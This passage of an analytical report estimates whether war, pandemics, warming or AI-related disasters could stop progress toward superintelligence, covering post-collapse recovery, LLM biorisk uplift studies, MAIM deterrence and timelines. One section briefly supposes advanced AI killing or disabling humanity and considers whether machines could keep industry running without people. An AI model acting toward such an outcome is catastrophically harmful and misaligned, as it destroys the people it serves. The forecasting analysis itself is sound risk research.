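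The Black Death killed people but did not damage their tools or fields. Medieval Europe's essential skills, such as farming and smithing, were also spread over thousands of villages, so even a plague that killed half the population could not eliminate any of them. Chipmaking skills are concentrated in far fewer places, so they could be lost.

Ray Kurzweil plotted how much computing $1,000 could buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and concluded that progress ran smoothly through the Depression and both world wars. American patent applications, by contrast, fell from about 90,000 in 1929 to under 60,000 in 1933 and about 45,000 a year in the middle of the Second World War. They did not pass the 1929 level again until the mid-1960s.

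Neither measure is very good. Patents miss whatever companies and armies keep secret. American industrial laboratories employed more than twice as many scientists in 1940 as in 1933, and the economic historian Alexander Field has argued that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century in the United States. But Kurzweil's plot has only about one machine for every two years and covers such a wide range of speeds that a five-year pause would hardly show.

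The wars also left the leading industrial country undamaged. Bombs destroyed Konrad Zuse's Z3, a pioneering computer, in Berlin in 1943, while British and American engineers kept building computers with military money. In Hiroshima, a bank reopened within days of the atomic bomb, and the city, which could draw on the rest of Japan, regained its population within a decade. After a global catastrophe, there might be no undamaged country to carry on the work or send help.

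### Skills that people lost

When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing. A few dozen scribes at each palace had used a script called Linear B to keep track of goods and workers, and without palaces nobody needed the scribes. Greeks did not write again for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. They could do this because writing had survived in Egypt and the Near East.

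Rodriguez collects other cases. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Europeans mostly lost the Romans' skill with concrete until the nineteenth century, though they could still study the Pantheon.

The most discussed case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its few thousand people eventually gave up bone tools and fishing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that there were too few of them to keep difficult skills alive. In his model, every learner copies the most skilled person in a population of *N*. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *α*, and *β* measures how much copies vary, so that a few learners do better than their teacher. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

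−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

A skill declines if the population is smaller than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577), where *α*/*β* is higher for skills that are harder to copy. The population needed to sustain a skill therefore rises exponentially with this ratio, from about 600 people at a ratio of 7 to about 12,000 at 10 and about 270 million at 20.

Critics doubt that this is what happened in Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on their environment and how often they move camp, and other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and shellfish yielded more for the same effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the model assumes that everyone learns from the best practitioner in the whole population, whereas most people in such societies learn from their parents. These are strong objections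 to the model as history. The formula is also a poor guide to societies with books and specialists, so the figure of 270 million can't be treated as a precise estimate for chip factories. But in those societies too, a skill people learn by practice can die out when few practise it, even if examples of the product survive.

### How many survivors are enough

Rodriguez (2020) had earlier studied whether a collapse would wipe out humanity within about a generation. She thought extinction was exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and nothing else was damaged, very unlikely if a nuclear winter or an asteroid killed 90 percent, and fairly unlikely if only one person in 10,000 survived, which would leave 800,000 people. She thought extinction became more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

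Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez acknowledges that this calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, and a long nuclear winter would strain every group at once.

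Rodriguez also argues that modern people would not simply starve. Henrich describes well-equipped European explorers, including the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, who died in places where local people lived comfortably. Rodriguez answers that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves, and that leftover food and goods would give everyone else between a year and a decade to learn. She says she spent only five to ten hours on this part of the analysis and drew on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

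In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), Robin Hanson used the record of smaller disasters to consider how likely one of that size is. He modelled them with power laws, in which the chance of a disaster more severe than *s* is proportional to *s* to the power −*α*. (This *α* is unrelated to Henrich's.) For deaths in war, *α* is about 0.41. Whenever *α* is below 1, rare giant disasters account for most of the expected deaths.

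The record contains no disaster that killed most of humanity, so Hanson had to guess how the law continues. If everyone were equally vulnerable, he calculated, there would be roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that killed everybody. He also worked out a version in which some people are much harder to kill, because they are remote or well supplied, and represented it with

1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*N*,

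where *S* is the disaster's severity, *N* the world's population and *D* the number who die. For small disasters *D* is almost equal to *S*. A disaster whose severity equals the whole population kills half of it, and killing 90 percent takes a severity nine times the population. Applying his exponent and his figure of 1 in 1,000 gives these rates:

| Share of humanity killed | Chance per year |
|---|---|
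| At least 10% | 0.25% |
| At least 50% | 0.1% |
| At least 90% | 0.04% |
| At least 99% | 0.015% |

With this formula, Hanson estimated a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of a disaster that leaves fewer than a hundred people alive. He assumed that a hundred survivors living close together could save the species, since groups of about seventy seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas.

The first row is about twice the superforecasters' rate for a catastrophe of that size. The rows below it depend entirely on Hanson's guess about the curve, which he called a crude first analysis. If the figure for a 90 percent loss is right, the chance of such a loss is 0.8 percent over twenty years and about 4 percent over a century.

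### How long rebuilding would take

In a later draft, Rodriguez considers what would happen if survivors fell back to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return quickly in a stable climate, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently after the last ice age. Industrialisation is the harder step, since it began only once. Historians disagree about how much luck was involved. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery in the eleventh century, and some historians think it came close to an industrial revolution.

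Her best guess is that farming societies would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise if history ran again. She then adjusts this estimate for what survivors would inherit.

| What would be different | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and remembered knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
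| Modern institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| *All together* | *2.7 to 90 times* |

Dividing 10,000 years by these factors gives a range of 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution came unusually early, the average is 90,000 years and the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from the adjustment for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the combined effect is to multiply the speed of recovery by between 0.5 and 9, and the best guess for how long recovery would take rises to between 1,100 and 18,000 years. At the lower end of the speed range, survivors would have little or no advantage over the first farmers. That seems too pessimistic, since they would know that germs cause disease and that steam can drive a piston. Rodriguez has since called the draft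 outdated, and now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) considers each stage of recovery separately. The move from hunting and gathering to established farming took about 2,000 years, the next step to a complex pre-industrial state about 2,500, and the last step to modern industry about 500. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming a favourable climate. China made much of the last transition in fifty years, but it could learn from countries that had already industrialised.

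Hanson expected a hundred survivors to restore today's population and productivity within 20,000 years if their numbers grew as fast as those of early farmers, which doubled every thousand years. A population with plenty of land and some knowledge of hygiene would probably grow much faster. The population of colonial America doubled about every 25 years, partly through immigration. At that rate, a hundred people would become 800 million in under six centuries.

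At the other extreme, one reader of Rodriguez's draft expected most collapses to leave survivors with well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. Much of the gap between ten years and 33,000 comes from different definitions of collapse. Restarting an industrial society with living engineers and standing power stations is easier than reinventing one from whatever clues remain after everyone who ever worked in one has died.

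### Coal, oil and heat

Britain industrialised on coal that lay close to the surface. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a handbook for rebuilding civilisation, asked in a 2015 essay whether anyone could industrialise without such coal. In a passage reprinted in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he points out that the first steam engines were so wasteful that they were worth running only where fuel was cheap, and that engineers needed experience with them before they could build better ones.

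Renewable energy would not fill the gap straight away. Dartnell told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a solar cell needs silicon almost as pure as a microchip does, so only an already advanced society can make one. Survivors could build windmills and water wheels to drive generators, and could boil water with mirrors. Smelting iron takes more heat than mirrors easily supply. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* quotes Dartnell as writing that for smelting "there are few good options but to burn stuff".

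Survivors could burn charcoal, as some Brazilian steelworks still do. After a catastrophe that killed most people, forests would grow back over abandoned farmland within a decade or two. But as the population recovered, farmers and charcoal burners would again compete for land, as they did in Elizabethan England.

Dartnell's essay deliberately assumed the worst. In the interview he said that most easily reached oil is gone but plenty of coal remains near the surface, including in China and Russia. Rodriguez cites North Antelope Rochelle, an American surface mine that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. A Happier World warns that such coal is disappearing fast, and that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it.

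Hanson thought depleted resources would matter little, because growth rates do not seem to depend much on them. But his evidence comes from a world where a country without coal can buy it, so it is a weaker guide to one where no one has coal to sell. Still, a collapse this century would leave survivors enough surface coal for one more industrial revolution, and they could get metal by melting down the ruins, which would be easier than extracting it from ore ever was. A lack of fuel therefore seems likely to delay AI, and to prevent it permanently only after several collapses.

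### Further collapses and changed values

A second collapse would be harder to recover from than the first, because the survivors would find less coal and the machines and books of the first civilisation would have decayed. Rodriguez thinks natural resources would last for one recovery, perhaps a few, but doubts they would last for many. In Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario, where civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, each recovery would therefore be slower than the last.

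Jehn mentions a study of sixteen regions over 30,000 years, in which populations that suffered frequent declines recovered from them faster. Modern societies have had little practice at recovering from such declines. The declines in the study mostly lasted between 100 and 500 years.

Survivors might also not want to rebuild. Rodriguez doubts that such a refusal could last, because every group would have to forgo obvious benefits for centuries. Bans on single technologies have also left loopholes. Governments agreed to prohibit lasers that blind people permanently, and armies turned to lasers that dazzle them temporarily.

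Her argument is good against a rejection of all technology, but blocking superintelligence would take much less. Survivors who blamed computers for the disaster could keep electricity, medicine and tractors and refuse only to build large chip factories, which are expensive and hard to hide. Like any ban, this refusal would fail as soon as one capable country dropped out, though for several generations after a collapse only one or two countries might be capable.

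Haydn Belfield reviewed the research in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. In comments on A Happier World's script, he said that a collapse leading to extinction and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks it is more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* addresses the same question. The answer matters greatly for how people would live, but less for whether they would build AI, because dictatorships have wanted powerful computers too.

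### From a 90 percent loss to a chip industry

Suppose a pandemic kills 90 percent of humanity and leaves buildings and machines intact. About 830 million people survive, roughly as many as lived in the second half of the eighteenth century, and they have to operate industries that 8 billion people built.

Survivors would first notice missing skills. Suppose that only 20 people in the world can do a certain chipmaking job, and that each has a 10 percent chance of surviving. The chance that all 20 die is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If the industry depends on 200 such jobs, about 24 of them would have nobody left to do them. Colleagues and manuals could help to restore those skills, but a factory can't make chips if even one essential step is missing.

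The survivors would also have to revive other industries first, because each depends on the ones before it. For example, machine shops need electricity and steel, and lens makers need machine shops.

| Industry, in order | Delay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Food, clean water and public order | 1–10 years | Rodriguez's range for how long leftover supplies would last |
| Electricity, fuel and transport | 2–10 years | Guess |
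| Steel, glass, acids and machine tools | 5–20 years | Guess |
| Pure silicon and gases, optics, vacuum pumps | 10–20 years | Guess |
| Simple chips like those of the 1970s | 5–15 years | Guess; the first time, 24 years passed between the transistor and the microprocessor |
| Chips for training advanced AI | 15–40 years | Guess; the first time took about 50 years from the microprocessor |

The delays add up to between 38 and 115 years. The total could be less than 38 years, because people could work on several industries at once and some factories might need only cleaning and spare parts. It could also be more than 115 years if governments fought over what was left.

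A lack of money might hold survivors back longer than a lack of knowledge. In the mid-2020s chipmakers invested roughly $160 billion a year in factories and equipment, or about 0.14 percent of world output. If a tenth of the people remained and each was half as productive, the world economy would be a twentieth of its former size. The same share would come to about $8 billion a year, less than half the price of one leading factory. A government that badly wanted chips could spend several times that share of output, as the United States did on the atomic bomb. Without such a government, survivors might settle for simple chips for a very long time, since those are enough for radios and power stations.

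A nuclear war that killed the same number would be worse, because it would burn cities and factories and might cause years of failed harvests. If recovery took so long that everyone with industrial experience died first, the later rows of the table would look more like the original history, in which about 165 years passed between the arrival of cheap steel in the 1850s and the AI chips of the 2020s.

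On these figures, a 90 percent loss from a pandemic would probably prevent superintelligence for most of this century, but not for the whole period Chalmers allows. To block it until 2310, a catastrophe would also have to stop survivors from passing on their knowledge of how industry works, so that their descendants started from something like Jehn's pre-industrial stage, five hundred years from modern industry.

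### Libraries, leftover chips and downloadable models

Rodriguez expects survivors to relearn hygiene, crop rotation and basic physics from library books, and thinks it more likely than not that they could learn much advanced science as well. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. She counts some 700,000 in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries.

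Hanson was more sceptical. A hundred survivors cannot run an industrial society whatever they read, so he suggested stocking refuges with people who already live by hunting and subsistence farming. This is sensible for a hundred people but has little bearing on a world with hundreds of millions of survivors, who could spare some people to study.

Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that the main problem with libraries is that they don't present knowledge in the order survivors would need to learn it. A textbook may explain how engineers do something today, but not the simpler methods a beginner needs first. He would like someone to write a manual that leads from each step to the next. His own book is 300 pages long, and he described it as a tiny sliver of what survivors would need.

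Neither Rodriguez nor Dartnell discusses language models, which can now run on an ordinary laptop once downloaded. In principle a model could do what Dartnell wants, by turning a disordered library into instructions for the tools a village has. It would make mistakes, some of them dangerous, and it could not supply the trade secrets and practical skills that chipmakers never wrote down. The laptop would also need power, and flash memory can lose its contents after some years without it. Models would therefore help most in the first decade or two, when many experienced engineers would still be alive to correct them.

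Leftover AI chips could matter more. A pandemic that killed 90% of people would leave the data centres intact, with ten times as many chips per survivor, and chips age much more slowly when switched off. Developers who were already close to superintelligence might be able to finish it on old hardware, as they might after the loss of Taiwan's factories, if enough researchers survived and enough electricity was available.

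If superintelligence was still decades away when the catastrophe struck, old hardware and books would take the survivors only as far as their predecessors had got. *fruit picking as an existential risk* criticises people who study such risks for often dismissing recovery as trivial, and raises the possibility that progress would slow most when a society has used up what it inherited from earlier ones. If AI had needed another thirty years of research and only a tenth of the population survived, they would still have to do that research after rebuilding industry, with far fewer people to do it.

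## How AI progress changes the risk of catastrophe

This report has so far treated war, disease and warming as threats from outside AI development. Chalmers could not rule out that AI systems would themselves cause disasters that stop technological progress. If they could, the annual risk of catastrophe is not independent of the time until superintelligence, because the progress that shortens that time also changes the risk.

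The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey of May and June 2026 gives a rough idea of how AI progress changes the risk. The experts compared a slow world, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, with a fast one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow world and 10 percent in the fast one. AI accounted for about 30 percent of all catastrophic risk in the slow world and two thirds in the fast one. In both worlds, this leaves a risk of roughly 5 percent from all other causes combined. The experts therefore seem to expect AI to add new dangers without making the old ones much less likely, though subtracting medians is too rough a method to prove much.

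### When an AI disaster is a defeater

An AI disaster, like any other disaster, is a defeater if it ends the development of more intelligent systems before superintelligence exists. A nuclear war started by a false alarm from a simple radar warning system could be a defeater, but a superintelligence killing everyone could not, because superintelligence would already exist.

If AI+ kills or disables humanity, superintelligence may still follow, depending on whether the machines can run their own industry. An AI that designs chips better than any human may still need people to do repairs such as replacing a broken pump. Without those people, the power stations would eventually fail and the AI would stop working. The state of robotics at that point therefore matters a great deal.

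A much smaller disaster could lead to a motivational defeater, if it frightened governments into a ban that lasted.

The survey's dates help to separate these cases. In the fast world, only 1 of the 10 percentage points of risk falls by 2030, and 5 by 2050. Someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s should count little more than the first percentage point as the risk that catastrophe comes first, since most of the rest would come afterwards. Nearly all 10 points count for someone who expects AI to stay near the human level until 2100.

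### Engineered pandemics

Very few epidemics have come from laboratories. The flu pandemic of 1977 probably began with an old strain that scientists had kept frozen, and the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed to make effective biological weapons. With so few cases, forecasters have to rely mostly on judgement.

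The largest collection of such judgements is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. It rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was already five times their baseline.

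A later experiment suggested that the forecasters had read too much into the test. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks, with or without the help of language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no substantial increase in the number who finished. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 5.2 percent finished with AI and 6.6 percent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Before the trial, the median forecaster had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

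Models helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The remaining barrier appeared to be manual skill, which nobody can learn from a chatbot.

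That explanation now seems only partly right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the Active Site trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 60 participants with AI got as far as asking for materials, but only 29 ended up with a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's own studies were more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, they found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models are better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments.

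The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much models help novices in late 2026. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast for a large outbreak would rise to 0.7 percent, or to 1.3 percent if half the novices with AI succeeded.

An attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to account for motive by multiplying the number of people able to make a virus by the small share who would try and the chance that an attack would spread. He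 estimated that AI good enough to coach such people could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Eleven reviewers' median estimates were 0.1 and 0.6 percent. His range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so the estimate is very uncertain.

These epidemics could all be far too small to block superintelligence. Righetti's central guess is 2.5 million deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 killed about 15 million people in its first two years, and AI development sped up during that time. A better starting point is the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.8 percent chance that an engineered pandemic kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.01 percent a year. If AI multiplied that by five, as the experts thought it might for smaller epidemics, the risk over twenty years would be about 1 percent.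 The multiplier could be larger for the worst diseases if AI also helped people find new ones. Including that possibility raises Righetti's expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

Much of the increase looks avoidable. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study thought the yearly risk of a large epidemic would be 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. They thought it would fall back to 0.4 percent if models had strong safeguards and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen their customers and orders. But these safeguards included keeping the best models proprietary, and several companies still release strong models that anyone can download and modify.

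### War over a rival's lead

A country that falls behind in AI may decide to fight before the gap becomes permanent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gives the example of Russia after the United States invents AI that can do nearly all human work. Russia could soon lose its export markets, military power and global standing, which would make it more likely to act aggressively. Partly for this reason, and partly because China may invade Taiwan, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30 percent chance that war derails AI development by 2043. Derailing here means only delaying cheap, widely used AI beyond 2043, which is much less severe than a blocking catastrophe.

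In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed turning this danger into a form of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarise the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. No superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project first, by hacking it or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Because each side knows the other would do this, neither races to build superintelligence.

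If MAIM worked perfectly, it would be active prevention, one of Chalmers' motivational defeaters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence would stop progress permanently rather than slow it down. But a slowdown on both sides would leave more time for an unrelated catastrophe to happen first.

Critics mostly doubt that MAIM would be stable. Nuclear deterrence depends on visible events such as a missile launch, while an advance in AI may be a better algorithm on a computer that looks the same from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says such enforcement also assumes that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual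 sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A government that can't observe progress clearly may miss the decisive project and fail to prevent superintelligence, or it may attack a nuclear power over an ordinary training run.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that developers will protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage. If they succeed, a rival will be able to threaten them only with missiles, and each crisis will start much closer to open war.

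Hendrycks and Khoja's framing of the problem offers a reasonable reply. Capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had named the practice, so governments can choose only how well they manage it. This supports agreeing on limits in advance, but it also implies that rapid progress makes conflict more likely. Governments have begun to treat leading models as strategic goods. In June 2026, the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

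Nuclear experts put the chance of a war that kills 10 million people at 0.26 percent a year. If rivalry over AI tripled that rate, the chance over five years would rise from 1.3 to 3.8 percent. A war over AI would also be more likely than most to disrupt AI development, because data centres and chip factories would be among the first targets. Most such damage would still only delay AI development, as the loss of Taiwan's factories would.

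### Accidents in nuclear command and other critical systems

False computer warnings have put nuclear forces on alert before. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm. Each time, officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack.

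AI could make such checks better or worse. A good model might recognise a training scenario at once. But officers who have seen a system be right for years may stop questioning it, and few people could tell why it had raised the alarm. AI also leaves less time for anyone to object if commanders expect the other side to decide at machine speed. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful, but a president with ten minutes to decide and a single recommendation from an AI has less control than it suggests.

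Automated systems can also react to each other. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. Most prices recovered the same afternoon, partly because an exchange paused trading. Two countries' automated defences could escalate against each other in a similar way, with no outside body to pause them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 62 percent that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. An event of that size would hardly slow AI development by itself. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity, so an early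 accident might lower the total risk.

### AI as protection

Progress in AI could reduce other dangers, and natural disease is the clearest case. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (XPT) gave a 1 percent chance that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that forecasters had adjusted the historical rate downwards because better medicine and technology improve the response to outbreaks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI progress to lower the risk from natural pandemics but raise the risk from engineered ones.

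AI could do more to speed up the response to a new virus by designing vaccines in advance against whole families of viruses than by designing them faster once an outbreak begins. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but the first Western approval of a Covid-19 vaccine came in December. Trials, manufacturing and regulation took nearly all of that time, so a model that designs a vaccine in an hour would save about two days unless those steps sped up too.

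Earlier detection might help more, provided a government acts on it. An outbreak that doubles every three days is about 25 times smaller if it is found two weeks sooner. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), says AI is fundamentally changing how people build disease surveillance systems.

AI might help plant breeders choose varieties that tolerate a warmer climate, although testing them still takes several growing seasons. Warming is slow enough to leave time for those tests. Research on food for a nuclear winter would have to be finished beforehand, because the cold would set in too quickly.

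AI could also help to prevent wars by making arms control easier to verify. Models can search satellite images for missile silos or undeclared data centres far faster than human analysts, and a government that trusts these inspections has less reason to strike first. But the same ability might reveal where a country hides its mobile missiles, and a country that feared losing them in a first strike would have a reason to launch them early in a crisis.

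Protective measures often take longer to deploy than attacks because they need factories, trials or treaties, whereas an attacker can use a helpful model as soon as it exists. The superforecasters put the risk of a pandemic catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8 percent for engineered pathogens and 1 percent for natural ones, or 1.8 percent in total. If AI tripled the engineered risk and halved the natural risk, the total would rise to 2.9 percent. It could fall again once vaccines and screening caught up.

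### State risks and transition risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that affect whether it is safer to reach superintelligence sooner or later. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, the risk of an asteroid strike roughly doubles if the wait is twice as long. A *transition risk* comes from a single change, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and ends once the change is complete. Making the change faster does not necessarily reduce this risk. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

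Let *s* be the annual state risk of a blocking catastrophe, *T* the years until superintelligence, and *r* the transition risk that falls before superintelligence exists. The chance of getting there is

(1 − *s*)ᵀ × (1 − *r*).

Each extra year of waiting adds about *s* to the total risk, so waiting improves the odds only if that year's preparations lower *r* by more than *s*. If *s* is 0.08 percent, which is in the range that published estimates imply when AI is excluded, ten years of delay add about 0.8 percentage points. A safety programme that cut *r* from 5 to 4 percent in that time would make the delay slightly worthwhile.

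The last years before superintelligence may combine both kinds of risk. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent but triples to 1.5 percent for the final five years, because of a race between rival powers and easier access to dangerous biology. The chance of catastrophe in those five years is 1 − 0.985⁵, or 7.3 percent, instead of 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5 percent. The effect on the total risk depends on how many years came before them.

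| Years until superintelligence | Hazard stays at 0.5% | Hazard triples for the last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 39% | 42% |
| 300 | 78% | 79% |

The dangerous years nearly triple the risk for someone who expects superintelligence in 2031, but barely change it for someone who expects superintelligence in 2326. Even so, five dangerous years carry less total risk than twenty calm ones. Faster progress makes catastrophe more likely to come before superintelligence only if it raises the yearly risk by a larger factor than it shortens the wait.

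Forecasts can show whether anyone expects the danger to peak in this way. Besides its human panel, the Institute now asks four leading AI models for predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians from September. One model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's test in July, though nobody can yet check how good models are at predicting events decades away. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months than it expected, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Dividing both sets of forecasts into periods gives these annual rates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity:

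| Period | AI-related, experts, slow progress | AI-related, experts, fast progress | AI-caused, AI models | Any cause, AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The figures in every column fall after 2050, as we would expect if much of the danger comes from a transition. The fall is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because forecasters who are unsure how dangerous AI is would predict a fall anyway. If the possible worlds where AI is most dangerous mostly end before 2050, those that remain are safer on average, even if none of them has become safer.

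The distinction also affects when a halt to AI development would do the most good. If the hazard is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe during a ten-year halt is about 5 percent. If the halt begins after the hazard has tripled, the chance is 14 percent, unless the halt also ends the rivalry that made war more likely and keeps the most dangerous models out of attackers' hands.

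## How soon superintelligence may come, and what the forecasts assume

The total risk before superintelligence arrives depends on how long that takes. In November 2026 several forecasters sharply shortened their estimates after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### The newest dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, though their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has published regular updates since, and the dates have moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated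 coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher even odds of arriving before 2029.

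AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything is close to Chalmers' AI+, but it is not yet AI++.

Such dates are very sensitive to growth rates that nobody can measure well. In August the AI Futures Project published a simple model of when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would need to make them twenty times as fast. He also estimated that the gain over unaided work, which is the speed multiple minus one, was doubling every five months. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which staff surveys at Anthropic suggested, the date would be late 2027.

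Lifland and colleagues used several extrapolations to estimate when a superhuman researcher might arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself. Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November, and they don't yet know why it was wrong.

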